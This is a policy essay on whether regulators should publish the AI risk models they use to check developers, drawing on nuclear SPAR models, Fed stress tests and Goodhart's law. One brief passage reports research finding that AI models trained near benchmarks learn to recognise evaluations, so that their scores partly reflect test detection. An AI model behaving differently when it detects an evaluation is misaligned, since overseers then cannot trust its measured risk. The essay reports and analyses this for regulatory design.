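# Should governments publish the risk models they use to check AI developers?

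## What a government reference risk model is and which parts could be published

A reference risk model is a risk model that a regulator builds and runs itself to check the estimates of the firms it oversees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one for every operating nuclear power plant it regulates. For artificial intelligence (AI), such models are still mostly a proposal. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, now have legal duties to assess how dangerous their systems are. But the developer, who knows the most about the risk, also gains the most from a low estimate. With a reference model, the regulator can compare its own estimate with the one the developer calculates and submits for its system.

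A government can build a risk model without publishing it. If it publishes the model, outsiders can find mistakes in it, and firms can dispute results they think are wrong. Firms can also work out which changes would lower their scores. Some of those changes are improvements, which lower real risk and modelled risk together. Others are tuning, which means changes to a system, a test or a report that reduce modelled risk more than real risk. A government can also publish only parts of a model. The NRC, for example, releases some parts of its reactor models to everyone and others only to the plant's owner.

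### Probabilistic risk assessment

Reactor engineers estimate accident risk by probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) breaks the method into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are for people and the plant. Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as the loss of the plant's connection to the electricity grid. An event tree branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail, and fault trees show which combinations of broken parts would make a given system fail. Multiplying the yearly frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each later step on a path gives the path's yearly frequency. If, to use invented numbers, the grid connection fails once in 25 years, both backup generators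 then fail one time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore power in one of ten such cases, the path has a frequency of 0.04 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 4 in a million per year. The sum over all paths that end in a damaged reactor core is the plant's core damage frequency. Later stages of the analysis cover releases of radioactivity and the injuries and environmental damage that result.

A sum over paths leaves out any path that nobody thought of. Reviewers of an early NRC reactor study were unsure that its list of accident sequences was complete, according to *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024). They recommended analysing real incidents in the same way, and in 1979 the NRC set up a programme to do it.

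### How the NRC checks plant owners' estimates

Plant owners have PRAs of their own plants. The NRC has its own set, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which Idaho National Laboratory builds for it. Coyne counted 67 of them in 2024. All cover core damage from internal failures, high winds and earthquakes, and 23 also cover fire. Each contains event trees and fault trees for a particular plant, but all the models follow the same conventions and use industry-average failure rates. An analyst who can use one can therefore use any other, and can substitute a plant's own figures when needed. Owners' models are generally more detailed. According to the NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013), SPAR is more advanced in a few areas, such as the recovery of electrical power.

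The agency uses SPAR mainly to grade past problems, such as an inspector's finding or a period when a safety pump did not work. The NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* explains that an owner who wants to change the terms of its licence relies instead on its own PRA, which has to meet a technical standard that the NRC does not maintain SPAR to meet.

When staff check a SPAR model against an owner's PRA, they compare the totals as well as the chance of core damage after each type of initiating event, the combinations of failures that contribute most, and the importance of individual components, which is roughly how far the total moves when one component fails. The more detailed comparisons show when two models reach the same total for different reasons. The minutes of a 2005 meeting of the NRC's safety advisers (Thornsbury, 2006, *Certification of the Minutes of the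 Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee*) list ten issues behind the differences between the two sets of models, including grid failures, pump seals and common-cause failures, in which one defect disables several components at once.

The NRC reported that about 80% of SPAR core damage frequencies were within a factor of 2 of the owners' figures. It attributed most of the differences to the use of industry averages in place of plant data, though in some cases a few modelling assumptions produced large gaps. The overall agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because the NRC benchmarks SPAR against the owners' PRAs and uses plant information that owners supply, so both can contain the same error. Peer reviewers who examined two of the models in 2009 made the more modest claim that SPAR was suitable for checking an owner's PRA and for prompting questions about it.

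The models also disagree in the cases that matter most to owners. Thornsbury's minutes record an NRC official's remark that the models often disagreed when a finding might be graded worse than green, the mildest grade. Both sides also examine those cases hardest, which may partly explain the disagreement. At the time, owners had no duty to report changes in their PRAs, and ten years later NRC staff were still comparing SPAR with whatever results owners chose to submit.

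In 2016 the NRC's steering committee on risk, concerned about the yearly cost of SPAR, had staff examine whether the agency could do without it. The choices were to keep SPAR, to run the owners' models, or to accept the owners' results. An AI regulator would face the same three. The committee stopped work on accepting results because doing so would have compromised the agency's independence. It then gave up on running the owners' models, after a preliminary cost analysis and little interest from industry. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reports the projections:

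| Fiscal year | Running owners' models | Keeping SPAR |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.5 million to $16.9 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $4.9 million to $6.6 million | $4.5 million |

There were other obstacles besides money. Owners used at least four different software packages, worried that proprietary calculations might leak from the agency, and were reluctant to give its staff detailed cost data.

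The cost argument rests on an analysis that staff never completed, and the Inspector General asked the agency to document its position properly. Baker (2018), in *Status of Recommendation*, recorded that the staff had missed their March deadline and wanted until the end of May. The independence argument does not depend on the cost figures. A contributor to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) used it to defend SPAR, adding that some owners' PRAs would not meet the agency's needs. The NRC kept SPAR, and its digital exhibit page *From Data to Decisions*, last updated in May 2025, still presents SPAR as central to how the agency quantifies risk.

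### What the public can see of the reactor models

The NRC publishes much of the material about its SPAR models but withholds the models themselves. Appignani (2015), in *Public Workshop on the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Models*, said that only a plant's licensee could have the model for that plant. The licensee applied by email, and the agency checked the corporate address against its roster of utilities before sending a CD-ROM. The disc contained the model, a report documenting it, and a comparison with the licensee's own PRA down to individual combinations of failures. The NRC expected the licensee to keep the model from the public.

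Yet public-interest groups attended that workshop, and the agency released the slides. Appignani (2015), in *Summary of the Public Workshop on the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, lists talks on data, human error, loss of grid power, success criteria and peer review. The workshop's ground rules ruled out questions about the agency's ongoing oversight and inspection work and, because of its sensitivity, the detailed modelling of particular plants. Much else is open:

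- Coyne describes a public website of failure data averaged over the industry, from which the NRC and the laboratory have removed proprietary information and plant names.
- The NRC's *SPAR Model Parameter Estimation-2015* (2021) sits among the agency's public documents.
- The agency publishes the results of its incident reviews every year.
- Schroeder, Henry and Ma (2013), in *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies*, discuss known deficiencies in the modelling and show, plant by plant, which upgrades each model still lacked.

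The rest is withheld for security reasons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC told staff to limit the release of plant-specific information that would clearly help someone plan an assault. Richards (2004), in *Guidance on the Withholding from Public Disclosure of Sensitive, Unclassified Information*, noted that staff had taken this to cover PRA models, their results and the documents behind risk-based licensing decisions. This broad reading was awkward because the agency was building risk analysis into its routine decisions. Later that year, Reyes (2004), in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, proposed to leave most risk documents open, largely because the same insights, including the combinations of failures that lead to core damage, were already public.

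Reyes would continue to withhold detailed computer models and information about weaknesses that a plant had not yet corrected. For temporary conditions, such as important safety equipment being out of service, the usual method was to delay release until the condition had passed. Reyes also considered the drawbacks of secrecy. The public has a legal right to take part in reactor licensing but cannot do so meaningfully without information about the plant, and tight restrictions could harm safety if plant staff shared less information with one another. The NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, a guidance page last updated in January 2023, still relies on this paper.

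The NRC gives the whole model of a plant to only one outsider, the plant's owner, and its reasoning does not consider whether owners might game the model. An AI developer might tune its system to whatever it receives. A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks would also have the NRC's security problem, because its pathways describe ways of attacking people. The NRC's practice is therefore a good precedent for splitting a model into parts, but it is a poor guide to which parts an AI developer should see.

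### What exists for AI in late 2026

No government appears to run a reference model for AI as of December 2026, though a classified one could exist. The closest official work is testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which measure what AI systems can do. Their capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate, but producing one would take several more steps. The European Commission's AI Office has gone a little further. In 2025 it invited bids, worth about €9 million in total, for technical help in supervising AI models, including risk modelling for threats such as cyber offence and chemical and biological weapons.

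Existing law mostly lets developers choose how to express their risk assessments. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms from such models. Developers may sign the accompanying code of practice to show compliance. The code is more specific than the Act and commits signatories to model each systemic risk, estimate its probability and severity, and report to the AI Office. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution, a risk score or a cell in a matrix, and may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

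California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires the largest developers to publish the framework they use to assess such risks and to summarise their assessments, but not to state how probable such an incident is. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, adds comparable duties from January 2027. A regulator with a reference model would therefore often have no developer estimates to compare it with unless it first required developers to provide numerical estimates in the same units as its own.

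The closest thing to a candidate model comes from outside government. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine models, each for a different kind of attack. Each model divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. The estimates for a particular AI system depend on its scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. Human experts and language models standing in for experts judged what a given score would imply for each quantity. The human experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see the group's answers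 and revise their own. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random many times, combined the judgements into ranges of risk.

A reactor analyst would recognise the structure of the cyber models, but the evidence behind them is much thinner. Pump failure rates in SPAR come from operating records across the US nuclear industry, whereas the key parameters in the cyber models come from people's judgement of what a test score means. A regulator that adopted such a model would have to defend those judgements to developers who disagreed.

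Another approach starts from safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that hires testers to break through its protections and measures the effort this takes. The developer then enters the measurement into a model of how much such obstacles discourage misuse. This method estimates the protection that safeguards provide, which is the parameter a developer controls most directly.

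### A worked illustration

An invented example, much smaller than any real model, shows how the pieces fit together. A regulator has a reference model of AI-assisted cyberattacks with two pathways, a pathway being one modelled route from an AI system to a harm. For each pathway the model multiplies four parameters:

Yearly harm = attempts × (1 − share blocked) × chance of success × damage per success

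On pathway A, criminals try to use the system 100 times a year. Safeguards block 80 of these attempts, 5% of the remaining 20 succeed, and that one success does $10 million of damage. Pathway B has fewer attempts, but they succeed more often and do more damage. Pathway C is just as real, but the regulator has not thought of it.

| Pathway | In the model? | Attempts per year | Share blocked | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly harm |
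|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 100 | 80% | 5% | $10 million | $10 million |
| B | Yes | 50 | 80% | 10% | $20 million | $20 million |
| C | No | 40 | 80% | 10% | $20 million | $16 million |

Modelled harm is $30 million a year and real harm is $46 million. The risk threshold, the level of modelled risk above which the rules require action, is $15 million, so this developer has to halve its modelled harm. The example is generous to the regulator because it treats every parameter for A and B as exactly right. The whole $16 million error, about a third of real harm, therefore comes from the missing pathway.

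### The layers of a model

"Publishing the model" could mean releasing any of eight layers, and a regulator can decide separately whether to release each one. The table lists each layer in the example and how the NRC treats the nearest equivalent for reactors.

| Layer | In the example | Nearest reactor equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways | The fact that the model covers A and B | General accident sequences are public; the plant's full model goes to its owner only |
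| Equations | The multiplication of four parameters | Reports on method are public; the detailed computer model is not |
| Parameters | The 80% blocked, the 5% chance of success | Industry averages are public |
| Data and expert judgements | Incident records and expert estimates behind the 5% | Public as averages, without proprietary details or plant names |
| Scenarios | Assumed conditions, such as how skilled the attackers are | Sensitive current plant conditions stay private until they change |
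| Test items | The harmful requests that testers used to measure the 80% | None |
| Thresholds | $15 million | The cut-off for a notable incident, a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, is public |
| Results | $30 million, or $10 million and $20 million separately | Yearly incident results are public; uncorrected weaknesses are not |

If a government publishes its test questions, a developer can train an AI system on them, which can improve the system's performance on the test. Reactor risk models have no equivalent to these questions, because publishing the procedure for testing a pump does not make the pump perform better.

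The layers are also less separate than they look in a table. Suppose the regulator publishes everything about pathway A except the share blocked. Anyone can divide the $10 million result by 100 × 5% × $10 million, get 0.2, and conclude that safeguards block 80%. Keeping one parameter private may therefore mean keeping the result private too, or publishing it only as part of a total. Publishing the full list of pathways also reveals which ones the model omits. A security researcher who knows about pathway C could notice that it is missing and warn the regulator, but a developer who knows about C could also learn that nobody is counting it.

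### Goodhart's law

This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* (1975) that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He was writing about the money supply. Economists had found seemingly stable relationships between money, incomes and interest rates, but these broke down in the early 1970s when the authorities tried to use them to guide policy. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

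Strathern's wording is stronger than the evidence justifies for most measures, since many still carry some information after they become targets. The weaker claim that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for their score on it is enough here. In the example, the measure is modelled harm, and the reward is avoiding whatever the rules require of a developer above $15 million. That incentive exists even if the regulator publishes only the threshold. The developer learns more about where the $30 million comes from, and so about the cheapest way to reduce it, with each further layer the regulator releases.

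## Reasons to publish: finding errors, treating firms fairly and obeying the law

Publishing any layer of a risk model can help developers tune their systems to it, so a regulator needs good reasons to do so. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, recently had to set out its reasons for publishing the models behind its stress test. The test calculates how much each of the largest US banks would lose in an assumed severe recession or market shock. It uses 21 component models to project each bank's losses and income under a scenario, such as a path for unemployment and house prices. The Federal Reserve used to publish only general descriptions of these models, but in October 2025 it released their equations, variables and coefficients and invited comments.

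The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) names four benefits of disclosing the models. The public could hold the Fed accountable and have more confidence that the tests are fair. Academics, analysts and banks could suggest improvements. Banks could plan better if they knew how their business affected their results. Investors, trading partners and rating agencies could better judge how risky each bank is.

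A bank cares about its stress-test result because it helps determine how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) the bank must hold. The bank's "stress capital buffer" is the fall in its main capital ratio during the test plus a year's planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If the ratio falls from 12% to 9% and dividends come to 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5%. If the Federal Reserve then changed a model so that the ratio fell only to 9.5%, the buffer would shrink to 3% even though the bank was no safer.

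### Finding errors

Kupiec (2018) argued in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders knew little about the accuracy of supervisory stress-test models because regulators kept the details confidential, which prevented independent checks. Kupiec used data from the 2008 financial crisis to show how inaccurate and undisclosed models could lead to a costly misuse of banks' resources.

A check of that kind needs a record of what happened. Bank researchers have the 2008 crisis, but there is no comparable series of AI catastrophes to test a risk estimate against. Outsiders would mostly have to look for missing pathways, weak expert judgements and faulty arithmetic instead. They need only the list of pathways to notice that pathway C is missing from the earlier example, but they need the equations and every parameter to reproduce the $30 million result.

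Incomplete publication can waste outsiders' effort. In late 2025, six trade associations for banks and securities dealers ran the Federal Reserve's published economic model to reproduce the recession in its proposed stress-test scenario. They got a fall in output of about 4.1%, compared with the Federal Reserve's 4.8% (Flowers, 2025, *Request for Comment on Scenarios for the Board's 2026 Supervisory Stress Test*). The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) gives the likely reason, which is that the documentation had left out how the agency set two of the model's inputs, potential output and the natural rate of unemployment. A commenter also spotted a plus sign that should have been a minus, but the agency's working model already had the correct sign. Both comments improved the documentation without changing any results.

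Another comment did find a flaw in the test itself, in its treatment of pass-through securities, which are bonds backed by pools of mortgages. Sellers can deliver many of these bonds under a common type of forward contract, so the prices of the bonds and the contracts should move together. But the proposed market shock widened the yield spread by 46.4 hundredths of a percentage point on all the bonds and by only 34.9 on the contracts. The Federal Reserve agreed that this was inconsistent. It lacked data on which bonds the banks held, so it assumed that 90% were deliverable and cut the shock on the bonds to 37.4. Traders know such market details better than agency staff do, and banks that hold the bonds also benefit from the smaller shock.

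Waiting to correct models can delay updates to the requirements based on them. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said in Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) that the delay would let the agency use public feedback to correct its models first. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the delay. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, he objected that it froze buffers at levels that no longer matched the banks' risks. A year's delay would probably matter more for AI, because a developer may release several new systems in that time.

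### Planning, equal treatment and leniency

A developer that knows the model can work out, before paying for a safeguard, whether it would bring the developer under the risk threshold. This helps only if the regulator keeps the model fairly stable, and it helps the public only if the developer chooses real improvements over tuning its system to the model. A regulator can also reduce surprises without disclosing anything. The Federal Reserve will average each bank's stress-test results over two years, and Bao (2026) reports in the Chinese-language article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the agency expects its reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements.

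If a regulator keeps its model secret, two developers in the same position could receive different scores without either knowing. The Federal Reserve guards against this by applying the same models to every bank, although this means ignoring some details of each bank's business. A bank can also ask the agency to reconsider its buffer, as Morgan Stanley did in 2025, when the agency agreed to recalculate. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) describes matching adjustments to two of the models, so one bank's correction could apply to the others. Morgan Stanley succeeded before the agency released the full models, which suggests that a firm can sometimes identify an error from its own results and a general description of the models.

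Equal treatment requires that all developers see the same material, though the public need not see it. In an October 2025 memorandum, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes a similar policy proposed for the Federal Reserve, which would generally give a bank non-public details of that bank's results only if the Federal Reserve gave other banks similar information.

The public needs access to the models to judge whether a regulator is lenient. Along with its new disclosures, the Federal Reserve proposed changes to its models. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, estimated that the changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. Sullivan & Cromwell cite the agency's estimate that all the changes together would have raised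 the ratios by 0.29 points, because a new model of banks' revenue offset much of the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, since the revenue model relies on figures from the banks, which would benefit from making them more optimistic.

Outsiders can examine that dispute because the Federal Reserve published the models and the changes. To judge an AI regulator in the same way, they would need its parameters and a record of changes to them. They would have little use for the test items, which are the part developers could exploit most directly.

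### What US law requires

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency must normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer the important ones before issuing a rule with the force of law. The Act exempts general statements of policy and rules about an agency's own procedures from this process, which is called notice and comment.

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington extended this duty to the technical basis of a rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited emissions from new cement plants, relying partly on tests at existing ones. Manufacturers could not get the detailed results and methods in time to comment on them. The court sent the rule back, reasoning that an agency should not base a rule on critical data that only it knows.

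The same court applied the doctrine to a risk model in 2007. It struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had not disclosed in time how it modelled the crash risk from tired drivers. But Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote in 2008 that the doctrine had no basis in the text of the Act. The Supreme Court, where Kavanaugh now sits, has never squarely endorsed it.

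The cement and trucking cases concerned evidence that an agency used to justify a rule, but a model can also be the rule itself. In *McLouth Steel Products v. Thomas* (1988), the EPA had used a model of how contaminants reach groundwater to decide which industrial wastes to exempt from its hazardous-waste controls. The appeals court held that the model required notice and comment because, in practice, the agency treated the model's results as decisive.

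The duty to disclose is therefore stronger when a model's output binds a firm. Suppose that in the earlier example a score above $15 million automatically required the developer to delay a release. The 5% chance of success on pathway A would then help determine the developer's legal duties, just as the threshold does. If the regulator only asked questions after a high score, the developer could answer with its own evidence, and any order would have to be based on that evidence. The NRC's use of SPAR to grade safety problems falls between the two, since a grade has consequences but the plant's owner can respond with its own risk assessment. A regulator that separated its model from binding requirements would have a weaker duty to publish, as long as its staff did not treat the score as decisive in practice.

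Courts elsewhere can reach similar results through general principles of fairness. The body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service gave the drug company Eisai a read-only copy of its cost-effectiveness model. In 2008 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that Eisai was entitled to a working copy, which it could test by changing the inputs.

The US Freedom of Information Act works differently, by letting anyone request an agency's records. It has nine exemptions, and several could protect parts of an AI risk model:

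- classified national security information
- trade secrets and confidential business information, such as a developer's unpublished test results
- internal deliberations before a decision
- law-enforcement techniques, if their release could help people evade the law

Another exemption covers reports on the examination of banks, but AI developers have no equivalent. The Act also has no general exemption for information that would help people game the rules. Agencies used to withhold some internal material for that reason, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading of the Act in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). A regulator worried about developers tuning to its model would now have to rely mainly on the law-enforcement exemption. If the agency bases a binding rule on the model, commenters could still argue that they had too little information to respond, even if an exemption applies.

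### The banks' lawsuit

Bank associations took these arguments to a federal court in Ohio on 24 December 2024, one day after the Federal Reserve announced that it would open its models and scenarios to comment. The plaintiffs included the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the Ohio Bankers League. According to the ABA Banking Journal, they complained that the framework was too opaque. They wanted notice and comment for both the models and the scenarios.

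Flowers summarises the legal case. Because the models and scenarios determine binding capital requirements, the associations regard them as rules with the force of law. They also argue that the constitutional right to due process entitles a bank to know in advance how the agency will calculate its requirement. Some officials had come to a similar view. Randal Quarles, a former Federal Reserve vice chair for supervision, said in 2023 that the way the agency ran the test was illegal.

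On 30 September 2025 the two sides jointly asked the court to pause the case while the agency carried out its reforms. The case was still on hold that December, with no ruling on whether a stress-test model is a rule. The board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by 6 votes to 1, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The agency must now seek comments on its scenarios every year, and on any material change to its models. Bao adds that the agency delayed averaging until 2028 so that the calculation would use only models that had been through public comment. The banks have therefore got most of what they sued for, but the case has produced no judgment that an AI regulator could cite.

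Publication may also invite new lawsuits. Kelleher (2025), writing for Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued in *Request for Comment on Scenarios for the Board's 2026 Supervisory Stress Test* that banks could now sue over each assumption and parameter. This is plausible, but a bank would have to show that a particular choice was unreasonable, whereas under the old process it could attack the whole test for lack of notice and comment.

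### Do comments push the model one way?

Barr predicted that banks would object to anything that raised their capital requirements and ignore places where the models underestimated risk. Responding to their comments would then weaken the requirements over time, which he called a "one-way ratchet".

Comments on a published risk model can make its total less accurate even if every comment is correct. Suppose an AI regulator estimates the harm from pathway A at $15 million when it is really $10 million, and the harm from pathway B at $15 million when it is really $20 million. The errors cancel, so the total of $30 million is right. If the developer proves that the figure for A is too high and the regulator corrects it, the total falls to $25 million, which is $5 million too low.

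The comments on the 2026 scenarios offer a first test of Barr's prediction. The Federal Reserve received five. The six trade associations called parts of the scenario too severe and implausible. Kelleher called it watered down and easy to predict, but asked the agency to withdraw the whole proposal and suggested no harsher value for any variable. The agency's review records no request from anyone else for a harsher value either. The main numbers in dispute were these:

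| Assumption | What commenters wanted | Proposed | Final | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in commercial property prices | A smaller fall, or a better explanation | 40% | 39% | New data |
| Peak yield spread on medium-grade (BBB) corporate bonds | 4.8 points | 5.7 points | 5.7 points | No change |
| Fall in share prices | A fall closer to past crises | 54% | 58% | New data |
| Fall in dividends in the market shock | 10% | 20% | 20% | No change |
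| Spread shock on pass-through securities | A smaller shock for deliverable bonds | 0.464 points | 0.374 points | Comments |
| Rise in oil prices in the market shock | Shocks that fit together better | 77% | 27.9% | Comments |

The agency also changed which governments banks may leave out when the test assumes that each bank's largest trading partner defaults. The proposal listed seven countries. The final version exempts the United States and every government rated AA− or better, based on the median of the banks' own ratings. A commenter had asked for wider exemptions and for each bank to use its own rating. The change probably helps banks on balance, although a listed country with a lower rating would lose its exemption.

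Barr was right about the direction of the comments. Of the numerical changes in the table, the two that followed comments made the test milder, while the harsher assumption about share prices came from new data. The agency's proposed guide for share prices sets their fall at 50% plus half of the previous year's rise, up to a limit, so a strong market produces a harsher test regardless of the comments.

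There is much less evidence that comments weakened the test as a whole. The agency rejected most requests for milder assumptions, including on junk bonds and market volatility, and judged that reducing the oil shock did not materially affect the test's overall severity. PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) concluded that the agency had made few concessions. Some comments that served the banks' interests also had merit. The agency defended the smaller oil shock by saying that a rise of that size had better historical support alongside the assumed jump in credit spreads.

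But this was a single round, and Barr expected the effect to build up over years. Comparing the proposed and final scenarios would also miss any softening before the proposal came out, and Barr and Kelleher both believe the Federal Reserve had already made its proposals milder by then.

Comments on the models themselves are harder to classify. In early 2026 bank groups asked the agency to recognise the effect of hedges and avoid double counting, according to the Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*. Both changes would usually lower projected losses. The groups also asked for finer categories of assets, which would raise projected losses on the riskiest assets and lower them on the safest. Barr, the banks' main critic on the board, had criticised the proposal for removing this kind of detail, so he and the banks wanted much the same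 thing on that point. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two new provisions in the final framework came from public comments.

AI developers might not behave as the banks did. The banks' main letter on the scenarios was a joint one, so a bank could hardly use it to argue that the test was too easy on its rivals. A developer with strong safeguards might well want the reference model to penalise competitors with weak ones. But a regulator should not rely on developers or volunteers to point out where the model underestimates risk. The scenarios for testing the largest US banks drew only five comments, and checking a model for underestimates is a lot of unpaid work. An AI regulator that wants such checks would probably have to pay for them.

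## How a developer can lower the modelled risk without lowering the real risk

In the running example, the regulator's reference model covers pathways A and B but omits pathway C. The developer must halve its modelled harm of $30 million a year to meet the risk threshold.

Suppose the regulator now publishes the model. The developer sees that only A and B count, and moves staff who work on safeguards from C to A and B. Its system, which used to block 80% of attempts on every pathway, then blocks 90% on A and B but only 60% on C:

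- Pathway A: 100 attempts × 10% unblocked × 5% successful × $10 million = $5 million
- Pathway B: 50 attempts × 10% unblocked × 10% successful × $20 million = $10 million
- Pathway C: 40 attempts × 40% unblocked × 10% successful × $20 million = $32 million

Modelled harm halves to $15 million, which meets the threshold, while real harm rises from $46 million to $47 million. Another developer starts from the same position but pays for better safeguards that block 90% of attempts on all three pathways. Harm on pathway C falls to $8 million.

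| | Share blocked on A, B and C | Modelled harm | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 80%, 80%, 80% | $30 million | $46 million |
| Staff moved away from C | 90%, 90%, 60% | $15 million | $47 million |
| Better safeguards everywhere | 90%, 90%, 90% | $15 million | $23 million |

Nobody can tell these two developers apart by their scores, although attackers do about twice as much damage with one developer's system as with the other's.

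Moving staff also takes less work. If every percentage point of blocking takes the same amount of work up to 90%, the developer that moved staff did no extra work, because it gained a total of 20 points on A and B and lost 20 on C. The other developer had to do the work for 30 more points.

Each extra point of blocking prevents $0.5 million of harm on A, $1 million on B and $0.8 million on C. Moving ten points from C to B therefore lowers real harm by $2 million, but moving ten from C to A raises it by $3 million, so the net effect is a rise of $1 million. Following the published model increases real harm only when it moves effort away from work that would prevent more harm. This can happen without bad intent, because a manager who has to get A and B to 90% by a deadline may take people from C without knowing that C is dangerous.

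Many changes would mix improvement with tuning. If blocking on C had fallen only to 70%, real harm would have dropped by $7 million, to $39 million, while the score dropped by $15 million. The system would be safer, but $8 million of the drop in the score would not be real. If the developer had hired new staff for A and B and left C alone, real harm and the score would both have fallen by $15 million, and the whole change would count as an improvement.

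### Five ways to reach the same score

Moving effort between pathways is one of at least five ways to tune. In each row of the table, the developer starts from the original position and ends with modelled harm of $15 million.

| Channel | What the developer needs to know | In the example | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving effort to listed pathways | Pathways | Staff leave C for A and B | $47 million |
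| Choosing favourable values for uncertain inputs | Equations, parameters and the data behind them | The assumed chance of success halves on A and B | $46 million |
| Fitting safeguards to known test items | Test items | Tests show 90% blocked, but real attackers still face 80% | $46 million |
| Moving activity outside the model's scope | Scenarios and pathways | Half of the attempts on A and B go through a product that the model does not cover | $46 million |
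| Timing changes around the assessment | The assessment date | Safeguards block 90% on A and B in the month of the assessment and 80% in the other eleven | About $45 million |

A developer that also knows the threshold knows how far it has to lower its modelled risk. The table describes incentives, and there is evidence from banks, car makers and AI developers on how often firms act on them.

A developer can lower the modelled risk by choosing favourable inputs, without changing the system. The regulator sets the parameters of its own model but may have to take some from the developer, such as the measured share blocked. The developer also produces its own estimate, for which it chooses every input. Once the equations are public, anyone can work out which inputs matter most.

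SaferAI's cyber risk models suggest how much modelled risk can depend on whose estimates are used. For the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, Murray and colleagues compared estimates from nine human experts with those from language models. The humans estimated much larger increases in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. Estimates varied most for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do. In some of the other risk models, the language models gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline figures, which lowered average harm because that average depends heavily on rare, very costly attacks. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet. If a regulator did use them, a developer could halve its score by choosing whichever of two defensible sources gave the lower estimate.

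Preparing pupils for the specific questions on a test is an old problem in education. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. AI systems complicate the problem because they can also learn to recognise a test. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) concludes that once developers have trained a model on material close to a benchmark, the model's score also reflects how well it detects evaluations, and that existing data cannot separate this from what the benchmark is meant to measure.

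Timing matters most when assessments are rare. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers evaluate a system only to confirm that it is ready for launch, so they miss problems that appear only after release. A regulator that assessed systems once a year, on a date known in advance, would similarly miss problems that appeared only between assessments.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

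A score can stop tracking real risk for several reasons, and publishing the risk model affects some more than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. A developer with a very low score probably has a safe system, but the model's errors have probably also lowered its score. Suppose real harm averages $30 million across developers, real harm and the errors both follow bell curves, and error accounts for half of the variance in scores. A developer that scores $15 million then has expected real harm of $22.5 million, even if it has never seen the model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since a regulator that knows the size of the errors can correct for them with ordinary statistics.

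Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores move outside the range in which anyone has checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. For AI, the link between a hacking test and real attacks may hold for today's systems but not for one that solves every task. SaferAI's human experts gave more widely spread estimates as the test tasks became harder, so they were less sure of the link for harder tasks.

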